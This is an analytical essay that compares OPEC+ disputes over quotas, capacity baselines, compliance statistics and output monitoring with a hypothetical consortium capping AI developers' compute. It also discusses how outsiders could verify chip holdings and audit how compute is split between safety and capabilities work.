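The consultants preliminarily put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 mb/d, which Iraq rejected as too low. Kazakhstan also thought its figure was too low, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News gives a different assessment for Iraq, citing a Bloomberg report that the country claimed 5.2 mb/d and was assessed at 5.0, a difference of only 4%.

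Iraq wanted a quota increase far larger than that difference. Its target for December 2026 was 4.43 mb/d, according to Xinhua's *OPEC+ to maintain oil output for 3rd consecutive month in December* (2026), and its deputy prime minister for energy wanted 5.9 mb/d, a third more than the target and a million barrels a day above the consultants' figure. Iraq plans to expand, so it may have wanted room to grow. A high starting point would also have protected it from future cuts. If OPEC+ later cut a quota of 5.9 mb/d by 15%, Iraq could still pump 5.0 mb/d, about as much as the consultants thought it could.

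Iraq also argued from need. A senior official complained that the country needed to produce more to support its economy and that Saudi Arabia and other members were under less pressure, according to Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026). In *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather* (2026), the oil analyst Rory Johnston called the capacity estimate that Iraq wanted "unreasonably high".

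The war made it harder to say who was right. Iraq pumped 4.23 mb/d in February 2026 but only 1.70 in March, after the fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Russia produced 8.4 mb/d in October against a quota of almost 10. León points out that every country producing less than its quota can plausibly call the shortfall temporary. A capacity estimate then depends on a judgment about what a country could produce in better times, which consultants can't settle by measuring its current output.

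On 29 November 2026, OPEC+ postponed its decision on production capacity. Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) reports that members that objected have until the end of March 2027 to continue discussions, and that the group intends to decide by 6 June. Delegates told Astakhova and colleagues that existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter, although the official statement listed no targets.

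The next day, three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. The oil ministry denied this and called its position "purely technical", according to *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (Ya Libnan, 2026). The ministry also denied that any country had pressed Iraq to leave, although Reuters had reported that American officials encouraged it to. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) reports the ministry's view that disagreements over technical assessments are normal.

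Outside experts can narrow a dispute over facts, but OPEC's members also disagreed about what quotas those facts should entitle them to. AI developers would likewise still disagree about how to divide their total after an independent count of their chips.

### Three rules for five developers

In the invented example, developers A to E together hold 300 units of compute, plan to hold 900 in a year, and agree on a total of 600. They could divide the 600 in proportion to what each holds now, give each the same increase of 60 units, or divide it in proportion to the capacity each says it will have. We consider two cases of the last method, one in which every developer declares its plans truthfully and one in which E declares 120 units instead of the 60 it plans.

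| Developer | Holds now | Plans to hold | In proportion to current compute | Equal increases | Declared capacity, all truthful | Declared capacity, E exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | 200 | 160 | 200 | 187.5 |
| B | 80 | 240 | 160 | 140 | 160 | 150 |
| C | 60 | 180 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 112.5 |
| D | 40 | 120 | 80 | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| E | 20 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 75 |
| Total | 300 | 900 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |

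A and B would favor dividing the total in proportion to current compute, because that would keep them ahead by the same ratio. D and E would favor equal increases, which would let D grow 2.5-fold and E fourfold while A grew by only 60%. C would get 120 either way. If the consortium copied OPEC's requirement of unanimity, A could block equal increases and E could block proportional shares. One compromise would be to average the two results, which would give A through E 180, 150, 120, 90 and 60.

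Equal increases would give E 20 units more than it planned to hold. E could leave them unused, and the total would reach only 580, or it could rent them to A if the rules allowed members to trade. Like Angola, E would then have an interest in defending an allowance it couldn't fill.

The real developers would split in much the same way. If the total doubled from Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, OpenAI would get about 3.5 million H100-equivalents under the proportional rule but only 3.0 million with equal increases. SpaceXAI would get 1.2 million under the proportional rule and 1.8 million with equal increases. Anthropic, which was close to the average size, would get 2.4 million either way.

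Anthropic would care more about the reference date, because it expanded rapidly in 2026 and a baseline from the end of 2025 would leave out much of that growth. Oil is a mature industry, so its producers can argue over which year is most representative, but in AI even a baseline a few months old may be badly out of date.

Developers would also disagree about which unit to use for the quotas. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a developer with the newest chips would want the consortium to count power, while one with older chips would prefer to count operations. OPEC's members have a milder version of this problem, since their quotas cover crude oil but leave out some other liquids.

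Developers could also divide the total according to need. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI for nearly all their revenue, while Google and Meta have large advertising businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue, as Iraq does, that the same restriction hurts them more. Google and Meta could reply that they shouldn't lose compute for having other sources of income.

### Why a capacity rule rewards building early

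E's exaggeration in the example raises its share from 40 units to 75, and the other four pay for it. In general, if a developer's truthful share of the total is s and it multiplies its declaration by k while everyone else is truthful, its new share is:

ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

For E, s is 1/15 and k is 2, so its share rises to 1/8, or 75 units. If A doubled its declaration instead, it would gain more, going from 200 units to 300. If all five doubled their declarations, the shares would return to where they started. But if E alone remained truthful, it would get less than 21 units and could hardly grow, so each developer would have reason to exaggerate even if it only wanted to protect itself.

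Inspectors could stop developers from declaring chips that don't exist, but not from buying more chips to get a larger allowance. Suppose the consortium announces that it will measure everyone's installed capacity in a year. E could build 120 units instead of 60 and get the same allowance of 75, leaving 45 units that it would have to switch off, sell or rent out. If all five developers built twice as much as they had planned, they would have 1,800 units under an agreement that allowed them to use 600, and their shares would be unchanged.

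OPEC+ faces this incentive too. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC+ holds October production targets steady as focus shifts to 2027 quotas* notes that countries that have invested in capacity have reason to seek higher baselines. For an oil cartel, the unused capacity is mostly a waste of money, though idle wells can be useful in an emergency. Idle AI chips would be more dangerous to the agreement, because they would create the compute overhang that critics of the 2023 proposal feared, and any member that left could switch them on.

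Developers could measure compute on a date before anyone expected the talks, so that building more wouldn't win anyone a larger quota. But this rule would favor whoever was ahead on that date, and a fast-growing developer might conclude, as the UAE did, that it was better off outside. OPEC+ chose to update its measurements regularly instead, which is fairer to members that grow but gives them a reason to keep building.

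Oil & Gas Journal published one attempt at a compromise in Sandrea's 2003 article. He proposed dividing most of the total by capacity and reserving a small bonus for countries that had discovered new oil:

quota = capacity share × (total − all bonuses) + the country's own bonus

Sandrea proposed counting capacity only if a country could reach it within 30 days and sustain it for at least 90, and he recommended that each country prove this by producing at full rate for 30 days a year. A consortium could similarly count only chips that are installed, powered and able to run a test workload. Sandrea's full-rate test would suit chips less than oil wells, though, because a consortium trying to reduce compute use would be ordering its members to run every chip they have. The consortium could also replace the discovery bonus with one for something it wanted to encourage, such as safety research.

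### Contracts that developers have already signed

Counting only installed chips would also leave out data centers under construction or under contract. A developer may commit to paying for capacity long before the capacity is available. Suppose A has signed contracts for 180 of the 200 units it plans to add, and the proportional rule lets it add only 100. A would owe money for 80 units it wasn't allowed to use. It could rent them to another member with room under its own allowance. But if A rented them to a company outside the consortium, the limit would have moved compute to an outsider without reducing the total.

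The consortium could instead promise to honor every contract signed before a certain date. If B had also signed for 80 units, the two largest developers would take 260 of the 300 units available for growth. C, D and E, which had planned to add 240 between them, would have to share the remaining 40. Developers who heard about such a promise in advance would hurry to sign contracts.

Contracts also differ in how firm they are. Some may commit a developer to pay whatever happens, while others may be options it can drop or may depend on a power connection that arrives years late. Counting them all at face value would reward developers for announcing deals, much as a reserves rule would have rewarded OPEC members for declaring oil that nobody had checked.

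Two developers could claim the same chips. The chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI would count toward Anthropic's baseline if baselines measure the compute a developer uses, and toward SpaceXAI's if they measure the compute a developer owns. When the lease ends, SpaceXAI may want the chips for its own models, but its allowance may be too small to include them.

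## Did OPEC's members keep to their quotas?

OPEC's members have exceeded their quotas in most of the months that researchers have examined since 1982. But the number of broken quotas doesn't show how much OPEC has restrained output. A member can exceed a strict quota and still pump far less than it would have without one, or obey a generous quota without pumping any less.

### Colgan's four tests

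In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, the political scientist Jeff Colgan (2014) tested whether OPEC reduces its members' output. He studied output instead of prices because a correlation between quotas and prices proves little. OPEC may cut quotas when the price is low, and lower quotas may then raise the price.

His first test compared each country's output in the five years before it joined OPEC with the five years after. On average, output grew at almost the same rate in both periods.

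The second test compared output with quotas from 1982 to 2009. Colgan used monthly estimates from the EIA, because members that overproduce have a reason to misreport their own figures. The often-quoted claim that OPEC overproduced 96% of the time comes from this test. It means that the combined output of nine main members, not including Iraq, exceeded their combined quota in 96% of months. Individually, Iran exceeded its quota in 72% of months, Saudi Arabia in 82% and Algeria in all of them. On average, the nine produced 10% more than their quotas allowed, or 1.8 mb/d, which was more than Libya's output in 2009. Colgan notes that the economist James Smith put the average excess at only 4%, apparently using the same data for a different period.

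Colgan then checked whether output changed when OPEC changed the quotas. When the nine members' combined quota changed by 100,000 barrels a day, their output changed by only about 15,000 in the same month. Quota changes accounted for less than 2% of the monthly variation in output. This comparison would miss members that adjusted their output before OPEC's meeting or gradually afterward, so Colgan added a test covering longer periods.

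In that last test, he compared the depletion rates (yearly output divided by proven reserves) of 42 oil-producing countries between 1980 and 2010. OPEC members' rates were about 4 percentage points lower than those of other countries. Once Colgan accounted for reserves per person, investment risk, war, sanctions and a few other factors, the gap shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. Countries with a lot of oil per person can pay their bills without pumping fast, and they are also the most likely to join OPEC.

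Members that exaggerated their reserves would seem to deplete them more slowly than they really did. Colgan therefore repeated the test with other reserve estimates, then with output instead of the depletion rate, and got much the same results.

He concludes that a real cartel sets tough goals and meets them, while OPEC "sets easy goals and fails to meet even those". By easy, he means that members would have done most of what the quotas required anyway. *OPEC Theater* (Kemp and Van Doren, 2023) reports a case study that supports him, which found that in the long run Venezuela's output determined its quota, not the other way around.

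Colgan's claims that the quotas required little and that members broke them are in some tension. If the quotas had required no cuts, members would have had no reason to exceed them. Members regularly did exceed them, so the quotas were probably somewhat below what members wanted to produce. Colgan could still be right that the quotas required a modest cut and that members made very little of it.

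### What the tests could have missed

Michael Levi, an energy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, replied in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?* on the council's website. He calls the study impressive but thinks it goes too far in claiming that OPEC has little or no impact.

Levi doubts the first test because countries may join OPEC when their oil industry is taking off. Their output might have grown faster if they had stayed out, so steady growth after joining could be a sign of restraint. He also finds the count of broken quotas weak, since OPEC can expect some cheating and set its quotas lower to allow for it, a point Colgan concedes. Levi finds the test of quota changes more persuasive.

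Levi's main objections concern the depletion rates. OPEC's members may limit output by investing too little in new wells, which would not show up as compliance with a monthly quota. A government that limits investment this way also has less reason to make its country attractive to investors. Colgan's analysis would then attribute the low output to investment risk, when the underlying cause was OPEC membership. Levi argues that Colgan's method could not detect this, but he does not claim to know that it happens.

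Levi also argues that failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. Colgan's figures don't rule one out, since at the 95% confidence level they are consistent with members depleting their reserves anywhere from about 2.6 percentage points slower than comparable countries to 1.2 points faster.

Strictly speaking, the result means that if membership had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction a little over a fifth of the time. Levi interprets it as 75% confidence that membership matters, which he thinks no policymaker should ignore. He acknowledges that the probability that OPEC matters also depends on what else one knows about it.

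The possible effect is also fairly large in barrels. Colgan calculates that members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6% less than his model predicted when it ignored OPEC membership. In 2009 that came to 1.6 million barrels a day, or 2% of the world market. He doubts that this much oil has a major effect on prices, while Levi considers it far from trivial. Colgan's data therefore rule out tight OPEC control over its members, but not moderate restraint.

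### Evidence that members cooperate

Smith warned in *Inscrutable OPEC?* (2005) that the standard tests can hardly distinguish competition from collusion in the oil market, because nobody knows production costs precisely enough. He looked instead at how often one producer's output rises while the others' falls.

Competing producers' output should move in opposite directions about half the time by chance. In a perfectly run cartel, this would happen more often, because the cartel would keep shifting production to whichever member could pump most cheaply. In monthly data from 1973 to 2001, OPEC members' output moved in the opposite direction from the rest of OPEC's in only 33% of months (Smith 2003, the working paper for the article). For producers outside OPEC, compared with each other, the figure was 46%.

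OPEC's members thus moved together more often than either competition or a perfect cartel would predict. Smith explains this by describing OPEC as a "bureaucratic cartel", which finds it hard to reach decisions. Its members can agree more easily that everyone should cut than that one should give up sales to another, which matches their long fights over shares. Iraq moved against the rest of OPEC 31% of the time under quotas, but 50% of the time after OPEC exempted it in 1998.

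Smith concluded that OPEC was more than a non-cooperative oligopoly, meaning a few large sellers that react to each other without any agreement, but less than a frictionless cartel. His comparison of OPEC with other producers accounts for events that affect the whole world, but not for regional ones. Several OPEC members are neighbors, so a regional war can reduce their output at the same time without any cooperation. Smith also tested how members behave, which doesn't show how much oil they keep off the market.

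Quint and Venditti (2023), in *The Influence of OPEC+ on Oil Prices*, found that without the cuts of 2017 to 2020, oil would have been only 6%, or $4 a barrel, cheaper. They attribute the small effect to members not keeping to their quotas. By contrast, Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, in *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, estimate that OPEC's market power prevented more than 67 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1970 and 2021, which would have required keeping a great deal of oil in the ground.

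The two results are compatible. The larger estimate covers half a century, including twelve years before OPEC had quotas, and market power doesn't require quotas. Saudi Arabia is big enough to gain from limiting its output even if no other member does. OPEC's members have probably restrained output substantially over the decades, with a modest part of that restraint due to the monthly quotas.

### Smaller breaches after 2017

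Kemp and Van Doren compare members' output with their quotas from January 1993 to October 2007 and from 2017 to 2022. OPEC did not publish individual quotas between those periods. The last two columns of the table show the averages of Kemp and Van Doren's figures for Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. From 2017 to 2022, these four countries could nearly always have produced more than their quotas.

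| Share of months in which | All members, 1993–2007 | All members, 2017–2022 | Four members, 1993–2007 | Four members, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output exceeded the quota | 77% | 43% | 85% | 62% |
| output exceeded it by over 5% | 44% | 10% | 43% | 9% |
| output exceeded it by over 10% | 28% | 5% | 30% | 2% |

Kemp and Van Doren discount the improvement for two reasons. The pandemic reduced demand for oil, so members had less to gain by cheating, and some members could not produce enough to exceed their quotas. The six members whose quotas were below their capacity for most of the period overproduced 66% of the time, not much less than the 77% for OPEC as a whole in the earlier years.

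But their own figures indicate that the breaches became much smaller. The four members in the table exceeded their quotas by more than 5% in 43% of months before 2007, and in 9% after 2017. All four could have exceeded their quotas by more. Weak demand may explain part of the change, although the later period includes 2022, when oil rose above $120 a barrel.

Members also got better at following quota changes, carrying out 29% of each increase or cut on average in the earlier period and 45% in the later one. The five largest non-OPEC countries in OPEC+ exceeded their quotas in 57% of months, more often than OPEC's own members.

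### Restraint or inability?

Some members stayed below their quotas because they could not reach them. *Capacity constraints drive the OPEC+ supply gap*, by Kilian, Plante and Patel, examines February 2022, when OPEC+ produced almost 1.1 mb/d less than its quotas allowed. Angola's quota was 1.42 mb/d, but it could produce at most 1.19. Nigeria's quota was 1.70 and its capacity 1.54. Both complied fully without holding back any oil they could have produced. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, deliberately cut its output between February and June 2021.

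If quotas are holding members back, raising them should increase output. OPEC+ began to reverse its cuts in April 2025 and promised nearly 960,000 extra barrels a day over the following months. According to Petroleum Economist's *OPEC+'s extra barrels mostly made of paper*, only about 160,000 reached the market. A higher quota adds no oil if a member is already pumping all it can or has been ignoring the old quota.

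The Iran war made the statistics more misleading still. In May 2026 Iraq produced 1.40 mb/d against a quota of 4.33, because it could hardly export through the Strait of Hormuz. Petroleum Economist gives its compliance rate as 168%, and the rate for OPEC's eight members with quotas as 142%, but calls the group's figure "highly misleading". Its country figures fit a simple formula:

compliance rate = 2 − output / quota

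A member that produces exactly its quota scores 100%, and one that produces nothing scores 200%. A member whose output falls below its quota because of war damage or depleted oil fields therefore scores higher than one that deliberately limits its output to its quota.

### Promises to make up for overproduction

In 2020, the year of its largest production cut, OPEC+ introduced compensation cuts, which are extra cuts to make up for past overproduction. Each overproducer submits a month-by-month schedule for these cuts. OPEC+ requires only this promise, whereas the vitamin A cartel made its members make up for any excess at the end of the year.

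The promises became large in 2025. According to Argus Media's *Opec+ overproducers update compensation plans* (2025), six members had overproduced by a cumulative 4.78 million barrels a day between January 2024 and July 2025. That figure is the sum of 19 monthly rates, which averaged 252,000 barrels a day, or about 145 million barrels over the whole period.

Kazakhstan had the most overproduction to make up for, and it put off most of its cuts. Under the September 2025 schedule, it was to produce 100,000 barrels a day below its target in January 2026 and 650,000 below in June. Added together, its monthly cuts for those six months came to 2.54 million barrels a day. By February 2026, that total had risen to 3.49 million, according to Shafaq News' *OPEC* (2026). Kazakhstan had kept overproducing, and the excess was added to the cuts it had to make later.

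Iraq did somewhat better. Its pledges for the first half of 2026 fell from 0.75 to 0.61 mb/d between the two schedules, and Argus Media had already reported that its compliance was improving. Then the war made it impossible to tell whether Iraq would have kept the rest of its pledge. It had pledged to produce 0.08 mb/d below its quota in May but, with its exports blocked, produced 2.9 mb/d below it. If OPEC+ counted that shortfall as compensation, May alone would cover Iraq's six-month pledge almost five times over.

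Kazakhstan didn't have this excuse. The September schedule had called for it to produce 550,000 barrels a day less than its quota in May 2026. Petroleum Economist puts its output that month at 1.86 million barrels a day, 270,000 above its quota of 1.59 million.

OPEC+ also narrowed the gap between production and targets by raising the targets, which can make a member more compliant without any cut in its production. The Times of Central Asia reports that Kazakhstan's target rose to 1.628 mb/d in September 2026, when the group finished reversing a round of cuts announced in 2023.

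### Why Kazakhstan's government couldn't simply order a cut

About 70% of Kazakhstan's oil comes from three fields, Tengiz, Kashagan and Karachaganak, which Western oil companies operate. The government signed the OPEC+ agreement, but the companies decide how much to pump. "We don't control these processes there," energy minister Yerlan Akkenzhenov said, according to IntelliNews' *Kazakhstan will put national interests over OPEC+ oil limits, says energy minister*.

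In March 2025 Kazakhstan's government tried to cut production by 297,000 barrels a day, to 1.45 mb/d that month, by asking the companies to reduce output at Tengiz and Kashagan. According to Argus Media's *Kazakhstan seeks Tengiz and Kashagan output cuts* (2025), a deputy minister said the companies had received the request well. But production that month was 1.82 mb/d, 390,000 barrels a day above the quota. ROGTEC, an oil industry magazine, attributes the increase mainly to an expansion of the Tengiz project, which the American company Chevron leads.

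If the three big fields supplied 70% of that output, the other fields together produced only about 0.55 mb/d. The government would have had to shut down roughly 70% of the other fields' production to meet its quota. The compensation cut it later promised for June 2026 was 0.65 mb/d, more than those other fields' entire output, so it could not have kept that promise without the foreign companies.

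Cutting production at the other fields is also risky. Akkenzhenov said that reducing output from old fields would destroy them, according to investingLive's *Kazakhstan Energy Minister* (2025). He may have exaggerated, but Kemp and Van Doren explain that oil can clog the surrounding rock when a well stops, and that some wells never return to their former output.

Still, the government had some choice. Akkenzhenov also said that national interests came before OPEC+ and that Kazakhstan would support higher output at Tengiz. A country that benefits from the extra oil has little reason to press the companies hard, and it can blame them for the result. In public, Kazakhstan still presents itself as a loyal member. In November 2026, its energy ministry denied reports that it was unhappy with the consultants' estimate of its capacity and said that the country worked "in a constructive and coordinated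 manner", according to Birbayeva's *Kazakhstan and Six OPEC+ Countries Reaffirm Commitment to Oil Market Stability* (2026).

AI developers would have an advantage here, because they would be signing for themselves. A company that rents its compute can decide not to rent more, and chips, unlike oil wells, aren't damaged by being switched off. Google DeepMind's position might be closer to Kazakhstan's, since its parent company decides how to split chips between DeepMind and the cloud business. A consortium would therefore need the signature of whoever controls the chips.

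### When would a compute cap change anything?

The five invented developers together hold 300 units of compute and plan to hold 900 in a year. Suppose they announce a cap of 900 and divide it in proportion to what each holds now. Each developer gets exactly what it had already planned to hold, so all five comply without changing their plans.

The table compares this with some other outcomes, using the compliance formula from the oil market.

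| Situation | Cap | Would have held without the cap | Actually hold | Compliance rate | Reduction due to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose cap, everyone complies | 900 | 900 | 900 | 100% | 0 |
| Loose cap, chip shortage | 900 | 700 | 700 | 122% | 0 |
| Strict cap, everyone complies | 600 | 900 | 600 | 100% | 300 |
| Strict cap, exceeded by 10% | 600 | 900 | 660 | 90% | 240 |

The agreement with the worst compliance rate keeps 240 units out of use, while the one with the best rate has no effect. A consortium whose members exceeded a strict cap by 10%, as OPEC's nine main members did on average, could still slow AI development considerably, even though it would look like a failure if judged only by Colgan's second test.

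A cap can also restrain some members and not others. If the developers equally divided the 600 units of growth allowed under the loose cap, each could add 120. A would have to stop at 220 units instead of 300, and B at 200 instead of 240. C could grow exactly as much as it planned, and D and E would be allowed more growth than they planned. The five would end up with 780 units in total, so even this cap would have some effect, but only on A and B, the two largest developers.

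To judge a cap, outsiders therefore need to estimate what each developer would have done without it. They could start with the developers' own plans, but a developer that expects negotiations can inflate them to make a loose cap look strict. Budgets and contracts from before the talks would be harder to fake. Even honest plans can become outdated, as in the chip shortage in the table, when developers could not have reached 900 units even without a cap.

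Once the cap was in force, the consortium could better judge whether it was limiting members' compute. If the consortium raised the cap and members' compute barely grew, the old cap had probably not been holding them back, much as OPEC+ found in 2025. If members could trade their allowances, a price close to zero would suggest the same thing, because members wouldn't pay for allowances they didn't need.

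OPEC's members might prefer not to find out whether their quotas work. Colgan argues that OPEC survives because its reputation as a cartel benefits its members politically, and he finds that other countries send more ambassadors to OPEC members than to comparable states. AI developers could benefit similarly from a cap that didn't slow their compute growth, if it convinced the public or lawmakers that the industry was already restraining itself.

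## Could developers see whether rivals were keeping to their allowances?

OPEC's compliance rates depend on estimates of what each country pumps, and the countries' own figures are often unreliable. Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018) point out in *OPEC Oil Production Data* that a member has reason to overstate its output when it wants a larger quota and to understate it when it has exceeded its quota.

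Iraq's reported output looked doubtful both before and after OPEC set its new quota. In September 2016, as OPEC prepared to assign quotas, Iraq reported almost 4.8 million barrels a day (mb/d), while outside estimates averaged about 4.5. The resulting agreement allowed it 4.351 mb/d. From September 2017, its oil ministry reported 4.36 mb/d every month, apart from a single fluctuation of 2,000 barrels a day. Mollet and Al Muhanna see strong signs of data manipulation in such steady figures.

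### How OPEC measures output

OPEC's monthly reports contain two sets of production numbers, one of which comes from the members themselves, according to Ocean Energy Resources (2022). OPEC+ judges compliance by averaging estimates from several outside organizations, known as secondary sources, which include Argus Media. A monitoring committee of OPEC+ ministers then reviews the results.

The secondary sources all work in roughly the same way. OPEC's members export almost all their oil by tanker, so the sources start with exports:

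output = exports + domestic consumption + additions to stocks

Exports are the easiest part of oil production to track. Large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and tracking companies collect the signals. The signals don't include the size of the cargo, so analysts assume a standard load, such as 2 million barrels for a very large crude carrier. They then compare this estimate with port records and reports from industry contacts.

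Domestic consumption is harder to estimate. Saudi power stations burn between 0.30 and 0.65 mb/d of crude depending on the season, and the official figures come out two months late. Satellites can gauge stocks by measuring the shadows inside storage tanks whose lids float on the oil, but they can't see through clouds or into underground storage.

In 2016 the sources' estimates of OPEC's total output differed by as much as 1.5 mb/d, or 4–5% of the total. Most breaches since 2017 have been smaller than 5%, so a single estimate could easily miss one. Averaging the estimates reduces the error, but less than it would if the sources were independent, because many of them consult each other before they publish. If six sources made independent errors of the same typical size, their average would have about 41% of the error of a single estimate. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it would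 have 76%.

The sources also disagree about what counts as crude oil. OPEC's quotas leave out condensate, a very light liquid that usually comes from natural gas production. Two large Nigerian fields, Agbami and Akpo, produce a liquid that can be classified as either condensate or ultralight crude. Since 2016 the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents oil-consuming countries, has counted it as condensate, while the news agency Energy Intelligence counts it as crude. Nigeria could therefore meet its quota according to one source and exceed it according to another, even if both agreed on how much the fields produced.

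OPEC+ chooses which sources to use. In 2022 it dropped the IEA after some members complained that the agency's data were inaccurate and that it had advised against new investment in oil and gas. OPEC voted to drop the agency minutes after the alliance approved a modest production increase, though the IEA had lobbied for more oil, according to S&P Global. In February 2025 OPEC+ also dropped the EIA and Rystad Energy, one of the IEA's two replacements, and added three other firms, MEES reported. The complaints about accuracy may have been fair, but this arrangement lets member countries choose their own monitors.

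### OPEC sees most breaches within weeks

Secondary sources usually have their estimates ready about a week after the month ends. OPEC published its average of these estimates for January 2026 on 11 February, according to Argus Media's *Opec sticks to oil demand forecasts* (2026). The IEA's February *Oil Market Report* (2026) put Iraq 0.19 mb/d above its implied target for January and Saudi Arabia 0.17 mb/d above. Even a breach that began on 1 January was therefore public about six weeks later.

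Publicity has not stopped the breaches. Jennings (2024), of the data company FactSet, reports that in July 2024 OPEC published compensation plans for the first time, naming Iraq, Kazakhstan and Russia. Kazakhstan kept overproducing even though the other members could see it. Slow detection makes cheating more profitable, but fast detection deters a member only if overproducing has consequences, and OPEC has no penalties.

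Measurements become less clear in a crisis. Saudi Arabia's production fell by 1.9 mb/d to 6.24 mb/d in August 2026, its lowest since 1990, after attacks on the country's Red Sea coast. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC+ Data Deck (September 2026)*, found this figure in a footnote to OPEC's report rather than in the main tables. Secondary sources' estimates in the same OPEC report showed the combined output of members with quotas rising by 0.63 mb/d.

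### What outsiders can see of a developer's compute

AI developers would start with some advantages in monitoring one another. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that it is technically feasible for inspectors to measure compute, for instance by examining operations per second or the connections between devices, and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. But outsiders know far more about how many chips exist than about who uses them.

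Chip makers' sales provide the best totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips by early 2026. But chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents all makers had sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and only 12 million if it takes six.

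Sales figures are also of little use for identifying who uses the chips, because cloud companies buy many of them and rent them out. Nvidia said in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud providers. Epoch AI concludes that the company is very likely OpenAI.

Data centers are harder to hide than chips. Epoch AI finds them through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their capacity using permits and company disclosures as well. Its researchers count the cooling units and fans on a building to work out how much power the chips inside need. According to TechSpot, these estimates can be off by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans run, and the researchers may miss some sites.

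Even a well-documented data center may have an unknown user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but it lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user. It projects that the site will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028. A consortium could use such forecasts to question a member about its growth before the new chips were running, whereas OPEC's sources measure oil that members have already pumped.

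Estimates of rented compute depend mostly on what companies disclose or the press uncovers. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 in two ways. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity implies 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its reported spending on cloud compute implies 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

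Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Developers evidently already try to measure each other's capacity. But OpenAI might have had reason to make its rival look smaller, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error.

A range of about 25% in either direction is large compared with the growth that an allowance would limit. In the invented example, A holds 100 units and may grow to 200. An error of 25% on 200 is 50 units, or half of A's permitted growth. Outsiders would notice if A tripled to 300, but they could not tell whether it had exceeded its limit by 10% and held 220.

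Outsiders can't reliably establish even the total compute of Google DeepMind or Meta's laboratory. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the rest with other uses, such as recommendation systems. Only someone with access to Google's internal records could say how much DeepMind gets, so a consortium would need inspectors there even if it limited only total compute.

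### Checking how a developer uses its compute

Checking limits on research or training would require access to every developer, because satellite images and electricity bills don't show whether a chip is training a model or running one for customers. Anthropic has published some of this information. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that outside evaluators should monitor.

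The AI Futures Project proposes minimum shares of compute for outside customers and safety research, which auditors would verify. The auditors would act like privileged employees and check that the compute a company claims to spend on customers does serve them. Safety research is harder to check because much of it also makes models more capable. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them.

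Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such an audit might work:

1. The company logs every workload, recording who ran it, on which chips and for how long.
2. AI systems and human reviewers classify the workloads by whether they make models more capable.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with an estimated error rate and descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it classified as not improving capabilities.
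4. A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

The chance of picking a project rises with the compute it uses. If misclassified work made up 10% of the compute in that category, a sample of 30 would include some of it about 96% of the time. If it made up 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. Reviewers would also have to recognize a misclassified project from its description.

Dean and Larsen consider this basic method too weak for a slowdown, when companies would be under great pressure to evade the rules. They argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, the error would be larger than the 5% that the AI Futures Project's example leaves for making models more capable. Auditors could still confirm that a company had cut capabilities work from more than half of its compute to about a tenth, but not that it had kept to exactly 5%.

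Restrictions on research would be even harder to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments verify them, including interviews, whistleblower programs and AI systems that review code and report only possible violations. One model for stationing auditors at AI developers is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has had full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

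But Scher also cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two AI models, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations. An auditor could not expect to notice the use of eight chips among OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents. This favors an allowance on total compute, because small experiments hardly affect the total, but such an allowance would also do little to slow research that needs so few chips.

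### The first embedded evaluators

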